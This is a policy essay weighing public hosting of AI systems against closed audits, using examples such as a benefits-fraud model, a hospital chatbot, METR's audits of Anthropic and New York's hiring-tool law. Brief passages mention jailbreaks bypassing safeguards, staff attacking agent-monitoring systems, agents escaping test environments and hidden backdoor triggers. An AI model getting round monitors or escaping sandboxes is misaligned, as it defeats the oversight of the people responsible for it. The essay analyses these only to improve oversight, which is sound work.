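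Curl eventually began handling most reports in public because it was overloaded. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity openly and to report only the serious ones in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that outsiders will help to assess and repair the minor flaws, and accepts that attackers will get slightly longer to exploit them. The same policy would suit many flaws in AI systems. Publishing the report about the toddler's dose at once would warn other parents, and nobody could use it to break into a system. But a trick for getting false claims past the fraud model should stay private until the city has dealt with it.

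### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

Once curl's team has confirmed a flaw, a programmer can usually repair it quickly by finding the faulty lines, changing them and adding a test. A neural network has no faulty lines to change, so its developers can train it further on corrected examples, retrain it on different data, or leave it alone and put a filter or a rule around it.

Retraining may leave much of the flaw in place. Suppose half of all claimants are paid in cash, and 80% of cash-paid claimants have irregular bank deposits, compared with 20% of everyone else. The fraud model adds 15 points to a claimant's score for cash and 5 for irregular deposits. After a complaint, the city deletes the cash field and trains a new model on the same records, which still show the old pattern. Without the cash field, the new model gives each claimant the average old score of their deposit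 group, irregular or regular.

| Claimant | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, irregular deposits | 20 | 17 |
| Cash, regular deposits | 15 | 3 |
| Transfer, irregular deposits | 5 | 17 |
| Transfer, regular deposits | 0 | 3 |

The repair lowers most cash-paid claimants' scores by only three points. People with irregular deposits who are paid by transfer, and who had no complaint before, now score more than three times as high. Anyone who tested the repair by changing "cash" to "transfer" would see no difference in the score and might conclude that the repair had worked. But the average gap between the two groups is still 8.4 points, down from 18.

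Language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since each weight contributes to many answers. Training the chatbot on the nurse's question might correct its answer to that wording but leave the error when someone asks in Spanish or about another medicine. Training it harder might make it refuse every question about children's medicine, including those from parents who need a quick answer. Retraining often works, as it did for GPT-5.6 against old contest attacks, though new variations of those attacks may still succeed.

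A filter takes less time to install and is easy to remove if it goes wrong. However, the flaw remains in the model and may reappear when somebody rephrases the question or uses the model through another product. Sometimes the best repair is to give the job to something other than the model. The hospital could have the chatbot take doses from an approved table, and the city could forbid caseworkers to stop a payment on the model's score alone. Twitter dealt with its cropping tool by largely abandoning it.

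Repairs also spread less easily between models. When curl's team fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the new release gets the repair. The later Gray Swan contest showed that models often share flaws, but retraining one developer's model doesn't fix a competitor's, because the two have different weights. Even the developer's own customers may stay on an older version for months.

Developers can share the report and a set of questions that expose the flaw. They have no good reason to refuse to share the toddler's dose report. For a jailbreak, each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, and a company may not want to help a competitor or admit a weakness to it. An independent coordinator could pass on the report without naming the company where the flaw first appeared. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long coordinated reports among software companies in a similar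 way and now handles some that involve AI. Sending the report to several developers at once, as in FLARE-AI, avoids relying on the first recipient's goodwill, but the finder must know or guess which other models are affected.

### What a rule could require after a report

Deadlines work best for steps that the operator controls. A law could allow three working days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to assess it. A fixed deadline for the repair is riskier. Another CISA directive gives agencies 15 days to fix critical weaknesses that its scanners find and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. CISA does not generally apply those limits to reports from the public, and a software patch alone often cannot resolve such reports. An operator with 30 days to retrain a model would be tempted to block the reporter's exact wording and declare the flaw repaired. A better law would require prompt protection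 for the people affected, such as a caseworker's review of every flagged cash-paid claim, and let the operator propose a date for the lasting repair.

The operator should also have to publish its assessment of each report, as the Swiss cantons' appointed bodies do, with its reasons and what it changed. If publication would help an attacker, the operator could delay it until after the repair, up to a limit. Publication seems to speed up repairs, since Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure led software companies to release patches much sooner. Operators could also publish the kinds of figures that federal agencies send to CISA, such as the median time to repair a valid report. An operator could easily improve these figures by rejecting difficult reports, so outsiders also need to see its reasons and have somewhere to appeal.

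After a repair, the operator should rerun the original inputs and then try new ones that it did not use in training, preferably written by somebody else. If the chatbot used to recommend an adult dose in 2% of such conversations, by the 3/*n* rule 150 new conversations without an error would show that the rate has fallen. The operator should also repeat older tests in case the repair has brought back an earlier flaw or harmed another group. With a hosted version, the nurse can try the question again herself.

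Some flaws will remain despite every attempt at repair. The operator would then have to withdraw the system, restrict it or defend keeping it. A hospital might reasonably keep a model that misses a rare type of fracture if its doctors miss more fractures without the model, but the hospital should say so publicly and tell the doctors which fracture to look for.

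## Closed audits compared with public testing

The nurse who reported the toddler's dose could see only the chatbot's answers. A selected auditor could ask the vendor whether anyone had tested the chatbot on questions about children, read the test results, and interview the engineer who approved the release. If a law can compel such an audit, it may not need to compel public hosting too, so the case for a hosting duty depends on which flaws closed audits miss.

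### What auditors can examine

An auditor of the city's fraud model could compare its flags with the outcomes of past investigations to see how many cash-paid claimants it had wrongly flagged. A claimant who tests a hosted version can show that being paid in cash raises the score, but not how often the people flagged were honest. At the hospital, an auditor could check the diagnostic model's answers against later biopsies. Investigation and biopsy records are private, so an operator can show them only to people who are bound to keep them secret.

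A developer can also let auditors use a model without its safeguards. The auditors can then measure how much harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards, while jailbreak contests measure how hard it is to get past them. Releasing the unprotected version to the public would create a risk of that harm.

Some flaws are in a company's internal systems, where people using a publicly hosted version cannot find them. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had done a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this,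 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Auditors can also find mistakes in a company's reasoning. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Some of that evidence came from a small survey of how staff used the models, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing the results. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, supported it.

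### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR neither requested nor received access to these models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

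Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence they could publish was an index combining many standard tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

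Testing only released models would have given a less definite answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump in ability, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the results from public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR also read the private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been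 more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two. Outsiders cannot discover this kind of misleading statement by testing a hosted model, because it concerns the company's internal estimates.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

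The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their own work. That is a reasonable defence, since the missing evidence was largely about what speeds up AI research. But outsiders cannot tell whether it justifies every redaction, because they cannot see what Anthropic removed.

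METR had at least secured the right to say when redactions affected its findings. Without that right, readers might not have known that anything important was missing. Some audits lose less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

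### Who controls the auditor

An audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives an auditor who hopes for more work a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. METR can afford to refuse fees because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for access.

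Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges replies that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

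His point about authority is hard to answer. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could report this but not prevent it. METR also acknowledged that it might later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is less convincing, because METR has published several unwelcome findings about Anthropic's reports. It also disclosed that one member of the autumn team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. But an honest auditor can be fooled. After reviewing another Anthropic report in 2025, METR warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer who tried to game the review.

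Even an honest closed audit is limited by how few people work on it. METR's two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, while Anthropic's week-long public demo drew about 3,700 hours of testing. METR's hours were far more useful for a question about internal research, but a few AI specialists are unlikely to think of what a claimant with irregular wages would try.

Audits also go out of date. METR's verdict on the July models appeared in November, about 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its former pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in 32.

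Finally, auditors who hold a company's secrets can lose them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that kept a copy of a developer's weights would be a much more attractive target.

### Compulsory audits of hiring tools in New York

These objections concern voluntary audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, makes audits compulsory for automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

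The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for a group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no such limit and does not require employers to stop using a tool with a poor ratio. It also requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor could follow the law exactly and never learn that a tool rejects nearly everyone over 50.

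*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 students looked for the required documents as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt, breaking the law or not using AI at all.

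For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that it had not created an effective system of audits. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered their products exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

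Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

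This record reflects badly on the law's drafting more than on auditing. If a law requiring public hosting had used the same definition, the same employers could have exempted themselves. The two complaints also show the risk of relying on a reporting page, because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them and so have nothing to report.

New York's law shows that requiring an audit is not enough to produce scrutiny. The auditor also needs a right to the data, someone other than the operator has to decide which systems the law covers, and a bad result must have consequences. An employer with a poor impact ratio currently has a strong reason to publish nothing, since the audit could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

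### Proposals for stronger audits

Several proposals from 2026 try to remove these weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a scale of assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time, while at the highest they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The proposal also extends audits beyond released products to internal uses of AI, information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

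Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic began doing this in October with six METR employees, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

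Permanent access is a good way to keep audits from becoming outdated, and a company will find it harder to mislead evaluators who are there every day. Using several evaluators also makes it less likely that they all share a blind spot or a conflict of interest. But comparing them to bank supervisors exaggerates their power, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access and can still require redactions.

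Only a law could change that. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full autumn report and endorses a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A more regular arrangement would give every unredacted audit to a regulator bound to secrecy, which could judge whether each redaction was justified. Perhaps nobody is responsible for judging this at present. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

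These proposals do much less to widen the range of people who look for flaws. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Repeatable tests would let more people check a result, but someone would still have to think of the right test.

### What the EU and six American companies have committed to

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with making weapons. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

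Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for testing. This resembles a safe harbour, but it covers only evaluators the company accepts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The code does not apply to narrower systems such as the city's fraud model.

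In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when each company agreed to set up its own safety team and find an outside auditor before the end of the month. The companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

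A company could keep its promise to hire auditors by signing a contract on December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines don't include one for releasing results either. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, which could make it stricter.

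### Which flaws each method misses

The two methods differ in almost every respect that affects what they find.

| | Closed audit | Public testing |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Can include weights, private records, interviews and models without safeguards | Inputs and outputs of the hosted version |
| Number and variety of testers | A few specialists | Possibly thousands, including people the system affects, though most try only briefly |
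| Independence | The operator usually grants access and often pays | Testers choose their own questions, but the operator may set the terms and judge the reports |
| Secrecy | Attackers learn little, and so may the public | Testers can publish, and attackers can learn from the same access |
| Speed | Weeks or months, and the result ages unless auditors stay | Obvious flaws may appear within hours, rare ones much later or never |
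| Cost | Mainly skilled labour, about 27 weeks of one person's time for METR's assessment | Cheap per tester, but the operator must run the hosted version and sort the reports |
| Public trust | People must trust the auditor and whoever controls the redactions | People can check some results themselves, but not what happens behind the interface |

An audit is likely to miss a flaw that appears only when someone asks an unusual question or lives in unusual circumstances. For example, an auditor with the city's records could measure the penalty for cash payments in a day, but might spend months testing for bias by race and sex without thinking of how people receive their wages. Twitter checked its cropping tool for bias before release, but users still found problems the company had missed.

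Public testers are likely to miss flaws that cannot be seen from outside, such as an agency ignoring the model's warnings, gaps in a developer's monitoring of its own agents, or a hidden trigger that clears any claim containing a certain string.

Adding a public test to an audit may find more flaws than adding a second audit. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which 50 are internal and 50 appear only in answers to unusual questions. An audit finds 80% of the internal flaws and 20% of the others, for a total of 50. A public test finds 10% of the internal flaws and 60% of the others, for a total of 35. If the two work independently within each group, together they find 75. Two such audits would find 66, and probably fewer in practice, since similar auditors tend to overlook the same flaws. These numbers are invented, and a public test that attracted only a few casual participants would add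 much less. But in Switzerland, which requires both for electronic voting, outsiders have found critical errors that the certifiers missed.

This supports the premise that closed audits are not enough, at least for systems whose mistakes depend on who is using them. The support is less clear for the hospital's diagnostic model. Patients cannot judge an X-ray, so an audit by radiologists from several hospitals, using scans from several kinds of machine, might find most of the flaws a public test would.

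The audit of the withheld general model has to come before any public test, because auditors can find out whether public access would be dangerous before anyone grants it. If they conclude that it would be, the public test should not go ahead. Public testing of a chatbot already on sale need not wait for an audit, because the public already has access to it and gains nothing from the delay.

The fraud model falls between these. A short audit before public testing could confirm that the hosted version matches the deployed one and contains no real claimant's data. It could also identify the fraud signals that cheats would most easily exploit, and remove obvious flaws so that the city doesn't receive many reports of the same problem. The law would need to set a deadline for the audit, because an agency that disliked public testing could otherwise postpone it by never finishing the audit.

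Auditors should return after the public has tested the system. If a claimant shows that cash payments raise her score, the auditors can use the city's records to answer a question they had not thought to ask.

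## Which systems to cover, when, and who pays

Whoever drafts a hosting law has to decide which AI systems it should cover. A city welfare agency's fraud model may have only thirty users, all caseworkers, yet its scores can affect every family in the city that claims benefits. A popular chatbot has millions of users, but most of them could easily stop using it.

### What should trigger the duty

Lawmakers could choose among at least four triggers, which would cover very different systems.

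| Trigger | Fraud model | Hospital's diagnostic model | Withheld general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No | No | Yes |
| Number of users | No, only caseworkers use it | No, only doctors use it | Not before release |
| Effect on people's rights or health | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody uses it for such decisions |
| Use by a public body | Yes | Only in a public hospital | Only if the government uses it |

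American policy is moving towards testing AI models once they reach a certain level of capability, though the testing would be private. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licensing. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order also sets up a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any compulsory scheme would need. That month Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of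 its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to do the testing.

Capability is a sensible trigger for requiring a closed test, because the concern is what the model could do in the wrong hands. It is a poor trigger for public hosting, because it would cover the models that are most dangerous to expose and leave out a fraud model with 20 inputs that can only score claims.

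The trigger for coverage also has to be public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a federal framework for "covered frontier models" that the administration reportedly finalised in early August but did not publish. In October, Conner (2026) still listed which models it covers among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. Nobody outside the government could use an unpublished rule like this to demand access to a system.

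A law that sets a numerical threshold should count the people a system affects, because counting users would miss the fraud model. A system's effect on rights or health is a better test for coverage, but it is hard to define, as New York found with its task force and its hiring law.

Starting with public bodies avoids much of this trouble. A city can list the systems it uses and write the hosting duty into its contracts with vendors, and a claimant cannot switch to another welfare agency. The law could cover any model that is trained on data and whose output a public body uses to grant, refuse or investigate something. An official outside the agency should decide doubtful cases. Private landlords, insurers and employers could come later, once a regulator has a register of the systems they use.

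### Systems already on sale

A duty to provide query access adds almost nothing for a chatbot that anyone can buy. A researcher can already compare its answers to a thousand pairs of questions for less than $100. But she lacks permission to probe the model, protection from a ban and a reliable way to get flaws repaired. For such systems, the law should therefore count ordinary commercial access as meeting the hosting requirement and concentrate on a safe harbour, a reporting page and clear version numbers.

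Commercial access has gaps. OpenAI warned that the stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra might constrain some research into software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A tester whose request is blocked learns something about the filter but little about the model behind it. That is usually acceptable because customers get the filter too, but some customers get a version with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Tests of Fable may reveal little about flaws that appear only in Mythos.

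The exception for commercial products should also not cover systems that other people build with them. If a city adds its own instructions and documents to a commercial model, testing the original model will not show whether the city's chatbot misstates housing law.

### When to test, for how long and who may take part

A public test before deployment can find flaws before they hurt anyone, but it also delays the system's benefits. If the hospital's model would catch five cancers a month that doctors miss, a two-month test postpones ten diagnoses. Delaying the fraud model would do less harm, because caseworkers can keep reviewing claims by hand. A test before deployment also cannot replace testing afterward, because there are not yet any real decisions to compare with the test results.

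A week of testing would be too short, judging by how late the first successes came in Anthropic's demo. Four to eight weeks before deployment would be reasonable for a city system, with a prize to attract skilled testers. After that, the hosted version should stay up as long as the agency uses the model, because many claimants will have no reason to look at it until they receive a letter. The agency could repeat the full test after a major change, but rerunning the inputs from earlier reports should be enough for a small update.

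Anyone should be able to send a few queries a day without an account. Registered testers could have higher limits and detailed scores. Only people vetted by an independent body should have access to a general model without its safeguards.

Some systems should be exempt. A spam filter does too little harm to justify the expense, and a research prototype need not be hosted publicly until someone uses it on real people. An operator should also get an exemption if independent examiners conclude that public access would be dangerous. A vendor's claim of trade secrecy should not be enough alone, though it may justify lower query limits. Each exemption should be public and should lapse after a year unless the operator makes the case again, so that an agency can't keep one long after the reason for it is gone.

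### What a public test costs

Running the model is often the cheap part. Suppose testers hold 300,000 chats, about as many as in Anthropic's demo, and each uses 2,000 tokens. If the model reads 1,250 of those tokens and writes the other 750, then at the prices Franzen gives for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the average price is

(1,250 × $4 + 750 × $20) / 2,000 = $10 per million tokens.

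The 300,000 chats use 600 million tokens and cost $6,000 with Opus. They would cost $12,000 with Fable 5.2, which charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same two rates for OpenAI's model. The R Street Institute mentions a small open model that costs $0.11 per million tokens, which would bring the total down to $66. If Opus wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before answering in each chat, that would add $30,000.

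Staff cost more than tokens. If an employee who costs $75 an hour needs an hour to check each report, checking 80 reports costs as much as all 300,000 chats with Opus. If one chat in 300 leads to a report, the operator will spend $75,000 checking 1,000 reports before it repairs anything. An operator that wants to cut costs should therefore spend on better forms and automatic checks, and worry less about the price of tokens.

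Agents cost more to run than chatbots because they work for much longer and need an environment to work in. On one set of programming tasks, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at one setting and $44.70 at the most expensive setting, according to Franzen. A short chat with the same model costs about four cents. At $6.72 each, the 271,588 attempts in the later Gray Swan contest would have cost about $1.8 million, though most attacks probably end sooner than a programming task.

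Each tester also needs a separate mailbox, files and tools, which the operator must reset after every attempt and isolate from real systems. Two engineers working on this for three months would cost about $78,000 at the same hourly rate, and they would have to update the setup whenever the real tools changed. The isolation has to be good, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026, and so did models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). An operator that cannot build a secure imitation of the real tools should host the agent without tools and leave testing with tools to auditors.

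Small developers face many of the same fixed costs as large ones but have far less money. Checking 1,000 reports takes one person about half a year, which OpenAI would hardly notice but a company of ten people would. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* similarly says that federal monitoring of powerful models could be costly, for smaller companies in particular. But exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a company of ten people can sell a fraud-detection model to fifty cities.

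The duty to host a system publicly should grow with the number of people the system affects. A developer whose product affects few people might need only a reporting page. The public bodies that buy the model should pay much of the cost through the purchase price. A shared hosting service, run by a state government or a university, could spare each vendor from building its own website and hiring staff to sort reports.

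Free access to a general model would attract many people who have no interest in testing it. At two cents a chat with Opus, a million free chats a day would cost $7.3 million a year, much of it spent on homework and emails. A small free allowance, with credits for researchers who describe what they want to test, would avoid most of the spending on unrelated uses.

### Harm from the hosted version

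People may also believe what a hosted version tells them. In 2023, New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to advise businesses. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, journalists at The Markup and The City found that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal in New York.

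The city left the chatbot online. In a recording made before the scandal was settled, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, discussed an airline whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information. "That can't happen to government," he said (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Stoyanovich, who had testified on the 2017 testing bill, called the decision to keep the city's chatbot running "reckless and irresponsible" (quoted in NYU Tandon, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

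It was still running nearly 22 months later, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) puts the reported cost of building its foundations at nearly $600,000 but gives no figure for maintenance. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable", but he was explaining a $12 billion budget gap at the time, as City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) recounts. The wider project had cost $100 million by the time of the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, which concluded that the city had managed the project poorly.

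The MyCity chatbot's failures are an argument for testing before deployment. A few journalists who knew what to ask found serious errors through query access alone, but business owners were already using the chatbot by then. At $10 per million tokens, 300,000 chats would have cost about 1% of what the city reportedly spent on the chatbot's foundations. The city did not withdraw the chatbot after the errors were publicized, so a hosting law would need to let someone outside the agency suspend a system with a serious confirmed flaw.

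A hosted version could do the same kind of harm as MyCity if people mistook it for an official service. It should have its own web address, away from the pages where people seek advice, and a notice beside every answer. Because notices are easy to ignore, designing the test around invented cases would protect people better. The site should also link to a caseworker for claimants who want to know whether they qualify for a benefit.

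Testers will type in private information even if told not to. Keeping records of what they type helps the operator reproduce flaws and notice abuse. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A hosted version could also delete its records after 30 days, except those a tester attaches to a report. The operator should not train on the records, and a welfare agency should not pass them to its fraud investigators.

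Dangerous content needs stricter treatment. The hosted version of a general model should keep all the safeguards of the commercial version. The safe harbour should protect someone who reports a jailbreak but not someone who uses it to hurt people.

### Withheld models and staged access

A hosting duty could conflict with a decision to keep a model from the public, as events in June 2026 show. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

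The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could match the one demonstration of how to exploit them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

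Anthropic has an interest in playing down the report, but if smaller models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 cannot have prevented much harm. The episode also gives developers who expect a repeat a reason to want fewer outside testers. Before the launch, the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, yet hundreds of millions of people lost access to the product because of one further report.

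A hosting law should therefore say how serious a flaw must be before it leads to withdrawal. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many dangerous tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon report would presumably rate low on how much it adds to existing tools. A government should not leave the scoring to the companies.

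The law would also need to make an exception for such an order, because an operator cannot offer a model to anyone who asks while keeping out everyone who is not American.

In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for them. This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. A law requiring companies to host models before release would have forced Anthropic either to expose models it considered too poorly protected or to stop developing them, and neither is a sensible result for a safety law.

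Staged access is a compromise. NTIA uses "structured access" to mean rules on who may do what with a model, and "staged release" to mean giving more people access as the developer learns about the risks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos, grew from 50 organisations in April 2026 to 200, according to the R Street Institute. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying this should not become "the long-term default".

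Each stage can supply evidence for the next. If 200 organisations send 1,000 queries each without a serious failure, the 3/*n* rule suggests that such failures occur less than once in about 67,000 queries of that kind. But security teams at banks will not ask what a lonely teenager would ask, so the next stage should include more people and different kinds of people.

The R Street Institute objects that selective access favours large, well-known companies and leaves small ones less able to defend themselves. This is a fair criticism of how companies have chosen their partners. A law could require companies to publish their criteria, reserve places for small organisations and independent researchers, and let those they refuse appeal. Most people would still lack access, because opening the model to everyone would also open it to attackers.

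### A rule for the benefits-fraud model

The hosted version should open after a short audit, run for eight weeks before the agency starts using the model, and stay available while the model is in use. Anyone could try a few invented claims a day and see whether the model flags them. Advice centres and researchers could register with an independent body to get higher limits and see rounded scores. The agency would pay, and its contract would bind the vendor to the same terms.

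Cheats could use the public test to practice making false claims, so its value depends on how much fraud it adds and how many honest families it helps. Suppose practice lets through 100 more false claims a year, costing the city $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total. Finding a flaw a year sooner would offset that loss if it spared 200 honest families from wrongly losing $2,500 each. Fewer families should be enough to justify the test, since losing $2,500 hurts a poor family much more than it hurts a city.

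If the auditors find that most of the model's signals are easy to fake, the agency should restrict the hosted version to registered testers. It might also reconsider using the model, since it would stop working once people understood it.

### A rule for the hospital's diagnostic model

The vendor should host a model it sells to hospitals, since many hospitals may use the same one. If hosting costs $50,000 a year and 100 hospitals use the model, each pays $500 a year. Every hospital should keep its own reporting page and publish any settings that differ from those of the hosted model.

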